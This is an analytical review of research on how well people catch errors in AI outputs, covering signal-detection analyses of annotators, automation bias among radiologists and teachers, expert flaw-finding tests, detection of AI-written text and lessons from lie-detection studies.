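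Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis, includes an earlier version of the analysis with enough detail to separate the two explanations. It splits the survey takers at the median attitude score and estimates how often each half missed errors and wrongly flagged correct figures. Converting those estimates to d′ and c gives:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
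| More skeptical half | 68% | 37% | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| More favorable half | 61% | 35% | 0.68 | +0.06 |
| Did not take the survey | 63% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| More skeptical half, had to type the right value | 66% | 32% | 0.88 | +0.03 |

These rates are for Asian American women aged 18 to 34 who worked quickly, had no chance of a bonus and saw three correct suggestions first. Other participants would have different rates, but in Beck's main model the gap between the attitude groups would be about the same size.

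The skeptics were stricter, and they also had somewhat higher sensitivity (d′). They were 66% accurate on the seven tables, compared with 63% for the favorable half. If people in the favorable half kept their own d′ but adopted the skeptics' threshold, they would gain only about 0.7 of those three points, so most of this small advantage looks like skill. The advantage is less certain than the difference in strictness, because the gap in accuracy is about three times its standard error, while the gap in how often the two halves flagged figures is more than four times its standard error.

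The skeptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on the unusually high number of errors in the figures. If both groups kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the favorable half would be more accurate whenever fewer than about 27% of the figures were wrong. At 10%, the favorable half would be right 65% of the time and the skeptics 63%. In a batch of 1,000 figures with 100 errors, the skeptics would catch about seven more errors and raise about 24 more false alarms. Hiring skeptics would then make sense if a missed error does more than three or four times as much harm as a false alarm.

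In the thesis, the difference in accuracy between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else is more than twice the difference between the attitude groups, and one of the contrasts between ethnic groups is larger still. Beck and colleagues nevertheless describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. The later analysis divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, which may change the comparison. From the fastest quarter to the second slowest, d′ rises from 0.80 to 1.08 and c falls from −0.08 to −0.33, so people who took longer were both more discerning and stricter. The researchers assigned neither pace nor attitude, so both results may have other causes. Careful people, for example, may simply take more time.

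Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to like AI more than other people do, will overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. AI researchers also know more about how these systems fail, which might matter more than their attitudes.

### Differences between tables and between people

Accuracy varied far more between tables than between attitude groups. Participants caught 82% of errors with garbled digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Most participants (79%) also wrongly flagged one of the three correct figures, which came from a BlackBerry report. Judging it required knowing that companies can account for emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. That table seems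 to have produced about three-quarters of all false alarms.

On the two tables that required this understanding, the participants' d′ was about −1.3, meaning they flagged the correct figure much more often than the wrong one. On the other five, it was about 2. The attitude groups differed by about 0.13. The d′ of 0.7 or 0.8 for the whole test therefore depends heavily on one obscure point of carbon accounting.

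The thesis also allows a rough version of the correction that Bond and DePaulo used. After the statistical model accounted for attitudes, working time, demographics and the experimental conditions, participants' accuracy still varied with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Luck alone would produce about that much variation, given how hard each table was and that each participant gave only seven answers.

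The share of figures that participants flagged varied more, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Chance alone would again produce a standard deviation of about 15 points, which leaves one of about 12 points for real differences. As in lie detection, people clearly differed in how readily they flagged, and most or all of the remaining differences in accuracy could have been due to chance.

The participants may still have differed in skill. Beck rounds the figures to the nearest point, so they are consistent with a true standard deviation of up to about five points in accuracy. That would correspond to about a quarter of a unit of d′, twice the gap between skeptics and enthusiasts. A spread that large would matter when choosing raters, but nobody can identify the better ones from seven answers.

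## When does domain expertise help a rater catch errors?

Careful reading can't reveal some flaws. Suppose a chatbot clearly explains why a patient should take a medicine, but recommends ten times the usual dose. A rater who doesn't know the usual dose has no reason to find this answer more suspicious than a correct one, so d′ is zero. Stricter instructions wouldn't change that, and a bonus would help only if it led the rater to look up the dose. Beck and colleagues' raters did worst on errors of this kind, which required knowing an accounting rule.

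*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI's medical answer to illustrate the case for expert raters. A novice might judge the answer's tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it gets the urgency right, separates established treatment from disputed treatment, and is no more confident than the evidence allows. The team has a stake in the conclusion because it works at Forum AI, a company that builds AI evaluations from expert judgment. The paper shows that an automated judge matches experts' verdicts better when given their written standards, but this doesn't test whether the experts are right. Still, the argument for experts is hard to dispute for questions with a factual answer that most people don't know.

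### Valid cues and prompt feedback

Psychologists used to reach opposite conclusions about how competent experts are, partly because they studied different kinds of experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, observes that researchers on decision making had mostly studied fields concerned with behavior, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on fields such as physics. Shanteau argues that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Experts tend to do well when what they judge doesn't change while they examine it, when similar problems recur and can be broken into parts, and when they find out whether they were right. Predicting what people will do is a task they tend to do badly.

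Daniel Kahneman was known for research on biases in judgment, and Gary Klein for studying how professionals make good decisions under pressure. Although they came from opposite sides of a dispute about expert intuition, in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agree on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain valid cues, which are signs the expert can perceive that reliably correlate with the truth. The expert must also have learned those cues through long practice with prompt feedback.

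Chess meets both conditions. Everything that matters is on the board, and opponents usually punish bad moves soon. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, which takes about a decade of serious play to develop. Ten years of practice without feedback may make someone more confident but little more skilled. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise require immediate, accurate feedback, and they warn against identifying experts by credentials or reputation instead of reproducible performance.

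A programmer reviewing a short function is in a good position to catch errors. Programmers run code all day and see within seconds whether it works, so they have had thousands of chances to learn what a bug looks like. A therapist judging whether a chatbot said the right thing to a distressed user is in a worse position, because the user's reaction may come weeks later, if the therapist hears of it at all, and many other things will have influenced it.

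These conditions are for trusting a judgment made on sight, but domain knowledge can also help a rater check an answer more slowly. A pharmacist who has no feeling that a dose is wrong still knows that the patient's kidney function matters and where to look up the limit. This checking depends on knowing the rules, which people can learn from a book.

Experts mostly learned their cues from other people's work, and some of those cues may not work on AI outputs. In a colleague's writing, a precise reference and correct use of jargon suggest that the writer knows the subject, but a language model can produce both while getting the substance wrong. Raters who judge one answer after another without finding out which were correct have little chance to learn better cues.

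### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Radiologists often have good cues and eventually get some feedback, for example from biopsies. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well radiologists resist an AI's mistakes. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category each time. It was right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

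| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Dratsch had expected wrong AI suggestions to sway the less experienced readers, but found it surprising that they also affected highly experienced ones, according to the RSNA press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

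When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a test using only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced group rated more than twice as large a share of mammograms correctly as the least experienced group, but still got more than half of them wrong.

These figures give a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′), which here measures how well radiologists told wrong AI suggestions from right ones. Radiologists who chose the wrong category when the AI was right had rejected a good suggestion, which counts as a false alarm. Those who chose the right category when the AI was wrong had rejected a bad one, which counts as a hit. Their share is a minimum for the hit rate, because others may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. By this estimate, d′ was at least 0.8 for the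 very experienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and about zero for the inexperienced.

The very experienced group had only five members, compared with 11 in each of the others, according to RSNA's release. Even so, their lead over the inexperienced readers is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger weakness, which the researchers acknowledged according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, is that nobody read the mammograms without the AI. The figure of about 80% is the readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, so we can't tell how many of their mistakes the bad suggestions caused. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies that don't establish how large the effect is.

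In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

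Without AI help, the three groups were about equally likely to call these scans unremarkable, and experience mattered only when the AI raised a false alarm. But each percentage is based on 30 readings. A reader who ignored the AI would also have shown no change, so the false-alarm result alone can't show whether readers recognized the AI's errors or distrusted it in general. Telling the two apart would require looking at what the same readers did when the AI was right.

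*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on this point. Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version of each case. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

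| | Right management, sensible estimate | Right management, misleading estimate | Median confidence in sensible estimates | Median confidence in misleading estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |

"Management" here means the choice of what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up. In the confidence ratings, advanced residents trusted the AI more than early residents did when it was right and much less when it was wrong. This pattern indicates higher sensitivity and shows that they weren't just ignoring the AI. The most worrying figures are for malignant cases, where early residents chose the right management 92% of the time with a sensible estimate and 48% with a misleading one. Each percentage is based on 25 answers.

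Advanced residents withstood the AI's errors better than Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists with 15 years of experience, probably because the tasks differed. The residents read text that already described the findings, so they didn't have to spot anything in an image. The misleading estimates also differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knows what the described findings usually mean could see that they didn't fit.

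Two radiologists decided on the right answers by consensus because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results. The advanced residents may have scored well partly because they had learned to think like those two radiologists. All of the advanced residents had also done the breast-imaging rotation, so the study can't show whether their advantage came from extra years as doctors or from practice with this kind of case.

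### How well experts do in different subjects

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts could judge AI-style reasoning. They assembled worked answers to difficult questions in subjects including medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic. Some answers were sound, and others contained errors that specialists had described. For several subjects, experts and a set of AI models took the same test. They had to say whether an answer, or a sentence within it, was correct, and explain any error they found.

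The team reports the first part as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sound items that the rater accepted with the share of accepted items that were sound. As with percent correct, a rater who accepts everything can score high, so the table also shows the score such a rater would get on the mix of items the experts saw.

| Task | Experts' F1 | Best model's F1 | F1 for accepting everything | Errors experts identified | Errors best model identified |
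|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 34% | 80% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 85% | 82% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 87% | 87% |
| Computer programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 60% | 77% |

The label "expert" is a poor guide to how many errors a rater will catch, as the two medical rows show. On the exam questions, one clinician working alone identified about a third of the errors and did only somewhat better than accepting everything. On surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians identified 85%, but they had the easier job of judging one sentence at a time. The exam answers contained mistakes that a language model had made by itself, on questions that the researchers chose adversarially, which may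 have made those mistakes unusually convincing. A single clinician is also too small a sample to represent the profession.

The law experts could usually tell that a sentence was wrong, but their explanations matched the recorded error only 59% of the time. Some mismatches may reflect reasonable disagreement about how to describe a legal mistake. Recchia and colleagues used an AI model to check for matches, and they note that it may have been biased toward certain styles of description.

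Programmers struggled particularly with arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. They identified the faulty reasoning in 26% of these arguments, while the best model did so in 40%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a flaw is easier to find when it leads to a wrong conclusion. An expert who already knows the answer may check the conclusion and skim the reasoning.

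None of this measures how much expertise helps, because no novices took the tests. It would be surprising if people who don't know Lojban could match the Lojban expert's 87%, but on the arguments about programs or the medical exam questions, the gap between experts and careful amateurs could be small or large. (For the mathematics and general science questions, the "expert" comparison is an AI model that had the correct solution in front of it, so it says nothing about people.)

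The comparison with AI is also becoming outdated. The first version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reported that experts beat even the best model on some tasks. In the 2026 version, which adds OpenAI's o3, no human lead is larger than the margin of error. The newest models in that version, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, and their successors are considerably stronger. A lone expert is probably further behind today's models on tests like the medical one than the table shows.

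### Practice with the particular kind of item

If skill comes from valid cues and feedback, the best rater for a task may be whoever has had the most practice with similar items, whatever their profession. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report an example in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles of up to 1,000 words and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from publications such as *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half under the same headlines.

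Five people took the first test of 60 articles. Those who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance, while one person, who edited AI-generated text every day, got almost every article right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to that person's, and all four did about as well.

| | AI articles identified | Human articles wrongly called AI | Average confidence (out of 5) |
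|---|---|---|---|
| Four people with little or no such experience | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five frequent users for writing | 93% | 3–4% | 4.4 |

With AI authorship as the signal, d′ is about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second. Almost none of this gap comes from a difference in strictness. The less experienced group was nearly as confident, which fits Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

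The frequent users received no training or feedback during the study, but they had probably had plenty beforehand, since someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts for a living knows where each draft came from. They had learned which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The other readers relied on plausible but wrong cues. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected human writing to be more grammatical.

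Learned cues can also go out of date. One of the five frequent users caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds. When the researchers switched to a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro, this person caught 17%, and then none when the model was instructed to write more like a human. Russell and colleagues attribute the failure to relying too heavily on signs of informality. Another frequent user, who hadn't used Anthropic's Claude, did worse on its articles, but three others who also hadn't used Claude had no difficulty. Despite these lapses, a majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

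*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link with chatbot use. In its version of the Turing test, 3,824 people each read a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from an AI. Each participant made a single choice, with some asked to pick out the AI's answer and others the human's.

People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were no better than others at telling GPT-4's answers from people's. With GPT-5, they were better at picking out the AI's answer, but not at picking out the human's. The participants' written reasons and choices suggest why. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, so anyone could use length as a cue. GPT-5's answers weren't, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Frequent users had switched to these cues when looking for the AI, while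 others still relied on length.

Unequal group sizes could account for part of the gap in d′ between the groups. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only eight judgments per task, so the log-linear correction limits even a perfect score to about 2.6. Splitting people by chatbot use lowers that maximum further, and most for the smaller group. The change in cues is better evidence that frequent users had adapted.

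These findings are compatible with Russell and colleagues' because the studies differ in nearly every way that matters in practice. A full article offers many more clues than a brief answer about a story. In the Turing test, asking for recipes a few times a week counts as frequent use, whereas Russell and colleagues' best detectors worked on AI-generated prose. Some people who performed near chance in Russell and colleagues' study also used language models, but not for writing. Zhao and colleagues collected one judgment per person, so they could compare groups but couldn't have identified an outstanding individual. But Russell and colleagues tested nine people, so nobody knows how common such individuals are, or whether their skill comes from using AI or from being professional writers and editors.

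Recognizing AI writing is also a different skill from judging its quality. Zhao and colleagues used only answers that correctly explained the story, so identifying the AI's answer didn't help a participant judge how good it was. The two judgments can even conflict, since a typo makes an article slightly worse but suggests that a person wrote it. A rater who flagged everything that sounded like ChatGPT would reject many good answers and miss errors in plainer prose. The results of both studies support choosing raters who have practiced the specific task they will do. But neither study asked frequent ChatGPT users to find a factual mistake, so the results give no reason to rely on them for work such as checking drug doses.

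## Why can credentials and experience fail to predict who catches errors?

A developer choosing raters can see their degrees, job titles and years of service, but usually not whether they have learned the right cues. These credentials are easy to mistake for skill, yet researchers have often failed to predict performance from them. In one study of police officers, the more experienced ones did worse.

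### Which radiologists gain from AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They analyzed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients, some with an AI's predictions and some without. For each of 15 findings, such as a broken rib or fluid around the lungs, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The ground truth was the average answer of five senior chest specialists, so if they averaged 30 and a radiologist said 70, the radiologist's error was 40 points. A radiologist's gain was how much their average error fell when they could see the AI's predictions.

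After a correction for luck, the radiologists' results ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3, with an average close to zero. To see how well a perfect predictor could do, Yu and colleagues sorted the radiologists by their actual gains. The upper half had improved by an average of 0.47 points and the lower half had got worse by 0.36. They then tried to predict the gains from whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialized in the chest, and had used AI tools before. The group predicted to gain more improved by an average of 0.07 points, and the group predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. None of the three facts predicted gains by itself either. The averages for the two predicted groups could each be off by about 0.3 points, so the study rules out a strong link between these facts and gains but not a modest one.

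These gains measure how much AI help changed a radiologist's accuracy, not how well the radiologist detects the AI's errors. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, radiologists who saw its prediction did 16.8 points worse. But only 371 judgments fell into that group, compared with 176,130 where the AI was off by less than 20, so catching all of these large errors would hardly raise a radiologist's average gain.

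Radiologists can become more accurate by trusting a wrong prediction. Suppose the right answer is 30, the radiologist thinks 70, and the AI predicts 0. If the radiologist compromises on 40, their error falls from 40 points to 10. Something like this may have happened in the study, where radiologists' error fell by an average of 2.7 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too low, and rose by 2.9 when it was too high by the same amount. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring from these results how the radiologists were thinking.

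### Weak readers who seem to gain most

We might expect AI to help the weakest radiologists most. Yu and colleagues show how easily an analysis can produce that result by accident.

Two equally good radiologists might both have a true average error of 10 points, with or without AI. By luck, one averages an error of 12 on the unaided cases and the other 8. With AI, both average about 10. The first then looks like a weak reader whom AI helped by two points, and the second looks like a strong reader whom it hurt by two. This happens because the analyst used the same unaided readings to measure skill and to calculate improvement, so bad luck in those readings makes a radiologist look both weaker and more improved by AI.

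If AI made no difference to anyone, this mistake would still produce a link:

false gain per extra point of unaided error = variance from luck / (variance from luck + variance from real skill)

If luck and skill contributed equally to differences in radiologists' unaided scores, a radiologist who scored one point worse without AI would seem to gain half a point more from it, because on average half of that difference would be luck. When Yu and colleagues deliberately made the mistake of measuring unaided error and gain on the same cases, they found a highly significant gain of 0.36 points for each extra point of unaided error. When they measured skill on some cases and gains on others, they could no longer distinguish the link from zero.

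Unaided skill did predict how accurate a radiologist would be with AI. Yu and colleagues sorted radiologists into five groups by their unaided error, and again used separate cases to measure their error with AI. The group with the lowest unaided error averaged an error of 8.0 points with AI, and the group with the highest averaged 14.9. So a test of unaided reading could help find accurate radiologists, but it couldn't identify those whom AI would help.

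### Greek teachers and wrong grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave experts an assessment that was always wrong, whereas the radiologists' AI was usually about right. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers, who averaged about 20 years of experience, saw one student exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. A randomly assigned label attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI. The teachers then gave their own grade.

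The original score was three points off in every case. On average, the teachers' grades were still this far from the fair score:

| | Label: colleague | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Score too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error for harsh scores by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the increase is about 14%. For lenient scores, they found no significant difference between the labels.

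Every score in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't distinguish teachers who are better at spotting errors from teachers who are more willing to change scores. A teacher who changes every score would do as well as one who changes only the wrong ones.

The figures also suggest a simpler explanation than special deference to harsh AI. The AI label may have slightly lowered grades in general, which would move teachers away from a fair score of 8 and toward a fair score of 2. If few teachers overshot the fair score, they gave the good work an average of about 6.6 under the "colleague" label and 6.4 under the "AI" label, and the poor work about 3.9 and 3.8. The gap between good and poor work was therefore similar under the two labels, at about 2.7 points for "colleague" and 2.6 for "AI". This gap measures how well teachers distinguished the students' work, so it doesn't show how well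 they could tell wrong scores from right ones. The lenient result is also too imprecise to rule out other explanations.

The AI label increased the error left in harsh scores by 0.44 to 0.53 points among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological skills highly. Its effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological skills lower. The effect didn't vary significantly with years of teaching.

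Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, less carefully describes younger, postgraduate and tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The estimates don't establish this, because they measure the difference between each group's responses to the two labels. If one group left errors of 1.0 points under a colleague's label and 1.5 under the AI's, while another left 1.7 under both, the label would affect only the first group, but that group would still correct AI-labelled grades better.

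### Professional lie-catchers

Expertise has also failed to predict accuracy in lie detection. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate at detecting lies than students and other citizens. Age, education, experience and confidence weren't significantly related to accuracy either. They note that most of the studies lacked things that help in real investigations, such as knowledge of how the person normally behaves.

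Two groups can be equally accurate overall but differ in how readily they judge a statement to be a lie. In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) looked for such a difference. They showed 44 North American investigators and 40 students, half of whom had received training in interrogation techniques, videos of suspects denying a crime, half of which were false denials. Training and experience made people readier to answer "deceit", but didn't improve their ability to tell lies from truths. They found the same pattern when they reviewed earlier studies.

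It would be easy to conclude that police work makes people suspicious of everything they hear. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I’d Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, tested this with confessions, where believing the speaker means thinking that he is guilty. Prison inmates recorded true confessions to their own crimes and made-up confessions to other people's. Then 61 students and 57 investigators judged ten confessions, five of them false. If we treat a false confession as the flaw to detect, the results are:

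| | False confessions flagged | True confessions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 54% | 37% | 0.43 | +0.12 |
| Investigators | 33% | 36% | −0.09 | +0.40 |

Investigators doubted denials more than students did but accepted confessions more readily, leaning toward guilt in both tasks. So experience can make the same person strict on one task and lenient on another, depending on what they have come to expect.

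Investigators judged 48% of the confessions correctly, compared with 59% for students, but were more confident. Investigators with more years in law enforcement also tended to be worse at telling true confessions from false ones (r = −0.35). The tape had only five false confessions, so one or two convincing liars could have had a large effect on these results.

It may make sense for investigators to believe confessions readily at work, where probably far fewer than half are false. In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues therefore told 21 students and 20 investigators that exactly half of the confessions were true. The investigators' bias toward answering "true" largely disappeared, but they were still right only 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Correcting their expectations made them less ready to believe confessions but did not enable them to tell true ones from false.

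Some professionals are exceptions. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports that two law enforcement groups and a selected group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging from videotapes whether people were lying about their opinions. All three groups had a special interest or skill in deception, so we can infer little from their success about ordinary police officers or psychologists.

### Credentials may measure something else

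A radiology qualification shows that someone could read scans well enough to pass. Deciding how far to trust an AI's probability estimate also takes statistical judgment, which a chest specialist may never have learned.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that radiologists have trouble combining AI predictions with their own judgment. In an experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions didn't improve performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. When both opinions rest on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two unrelated signs of disease would be. These errors may help explain why a chest specialty didn't predict gains in Yu and colleagues' study, since a specialist can read the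 shadow correctly and still combine the two opinions badly.

The explanation fits the teachers too. With the checklist, they only had to count correct answers to find the fair score, so a master's degree in literature gave them no advantage. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that they measured willingness to override a labeled score, rather than oversight when the right answer is uncertain. Investigators may likewise earn promotion by finding witnesses and physical evidence, which doesn't necessarily make them better at judging a stranger's manner.

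If this is right, a sample of someone's work should predict their performance better than their résumé does. Yu and colleagues found that people who were more accurate without AI also tended to be more accurate with it, which is consistent with this. But they didn't directly compare work samples with credentials as predictors of accuracy. They used credentials to predict gains from AI, and a credential could fail to predict those gains while still predicting accuracy.

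### Missing feedback

Long experience may also not help because it lacks the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein say expertise requires. Investigators who believe a false confession may never learn that it was false, and radiologists often don't hear how a case turned out.

Experts may miss an AI's errors even when they see evidence of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The classification was wrong, because both kinds of patient responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results they saw. According to the trade publication DHInsights, patients in the second experiment recovered equally often with and without the medicine, and the doctors didn't notice that either. They seemed no better at this than laypeople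 in an earlier study by the same team, although comparing separate studies is less reliable than testing both groups together.

The physicians' feedback was prompt but hard to interpret. If half of all patients recover without treatment, a doctor who gives everyone a useless medicine will see it seem to work half the time. The doctor can't detect the mistake from any single patient, only by comparing recovery rates between treated and untreated patients. Missing feedback is still a plausible reason for experts' failures, but these results suggest that receiving feedback isn't always enough to correct them.

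People probably fail to detect lies more because valid cues are scarce than because they rely on the wrong ones. The 2011 analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* compared the behavior that makes people seem deceptive with the behavior that actually goes with lying, and found that the two overlapped substantially (correlations of 0.59 and 0.72). People mostly rely on reasonable cues, but those cues are weak. More experience and better feedback can help only a little when liars and honest people behave almost alike.

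Kassin and colleagues put more blame on misleading cues, such as a suspect looking away, which a standard police manual recommends watching for. They also describe an earlier experiment in which observers who learned the manual's method were less accurate and more confident than untrained ones. Both accounts can be true if people's intuitions are better than the rules they learn. In Kassin and colleagues' first experiment, people who only heard the confessions were right 59% of the time, compared with 48% for those who also saw the speaker, as we would expect if visual cues distract people.

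### Unfamiliar errors

Cues that experts learned from other people's work may not fit an AI's mistakes, but this reasonable explanation can't account for most of these results. The lie-detection studies involved no AI. In the teachers' experiment, the wrong score was identical under both labels, so the kind of error can't explain why the labels had different effects. Goulas and colleagues also designed the errors to resemble human mistakes and used ChatGPT to check that AI graders make similar ones.

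Unfamiliarity with the AI's errors could have limited how much it helped the radiologists. The AI gave only probabilities, without marking the part of the X-ray behind each one, so radiologists couldn't see whether it had mistaken a skin fold for disease. But the 73 radiologists who had used AI tools before gained no more than the 63 who hadn't, so if unfamiliarity was the problem, general experience with AI didn't solve it. Experience with other systems may have prepared them poorly for this one's errors. Similarly, some of the people who were best at detecting AI writing in Russell and colleagues' study did worse when the model changed.

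### Confidence outside the expert's competence

Experts may also carry confidence they have earned in one area into tasks where they haven't earned it. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) argues that this happens when a new problem looks like familiar ones but works differently. The expert recognizes a pattern, feels sure, and doesn't check, while a novice, who recognizes no pattern, is more cautious. Mars predicts that experts will do worse than novices on such problems, but presents no new data.

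The investigators in Kassin and colleagues' study partly fit this description. They rated their confidence at 7.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 for students, and across all participants, more confident people were somewhat less accurate. But judging confessions is part of an investigator's job, so they weren't clearly working outside their field. Overconfidence may also better explain why experts don't notice their poor performance than why they perform poorly.

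People who consider themselves experts often discount AI advice, even when it is better than their own judgment, according to evidence reviewed in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiment on personal finance, people with high perceived expertise accepted less advice as the session went on, although the advice was always appropriate. By contrast, the tech-confident teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study seem to have leaned toward accepting what the AI produced.

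These people were confident about different things. Someone confident in their knowledge of finance has a reason to overrule the AI, while someone confident with technology may be more inclined to trust it, and a teacher can be confident in both their subject and the technology. Either kind of confidence can move a rater's threshold for rejecting an answer without improving their sensitivity, so a developer can't tell from an applicant's confidence which errors the applicant will make.

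Goulas and colleagues have weak evidence for their view that trust explains much of their result. They cite teachers' opinions that the AI behind a harsh score was competent and responsible, but teachers gave these opinions after they had graded the work. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's in both the harsh and lenient cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more able.

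### A narrow range of expertise

Even when expertise matters a great deal, it can seem unimportant in a study where everyone has plenty of it. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Height helps in basketball, for example, but it may be a poor guide to who scores most among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

Suppose that across everyone from complete beginners to leading specialists, expertise has a correlation of 0.5 with skill at catching errors. If we set the total variance in skill to 1, expertise accounts for 0.5², or 0.25, and everything else, such as care and eyesight, for 0.75. Now suppose a study recruits only qualified people, whose expertise has a third of the original spread. The contribution from expertise shrinks to a ninth of 0.25, or about 0.03, while everything else still contributes 0.75. In general, if r is the correlation in the whole population and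 k is the fraction of the spread that remains, the correlation in the study will be

r(study) = k · r / √(1 − r² + k² · r²)

With r = 0.5 and k = 1/3, the correlation falls to 0.167 / √0.778, or about 0.19. An extra unit of expertise still improves skill by the same amount, but the people in the study differ too little in expertise for it to explain much of the variation in their skill. The formula assumes that skill rises linearly with expertise and that the variation from other causes stays the same.

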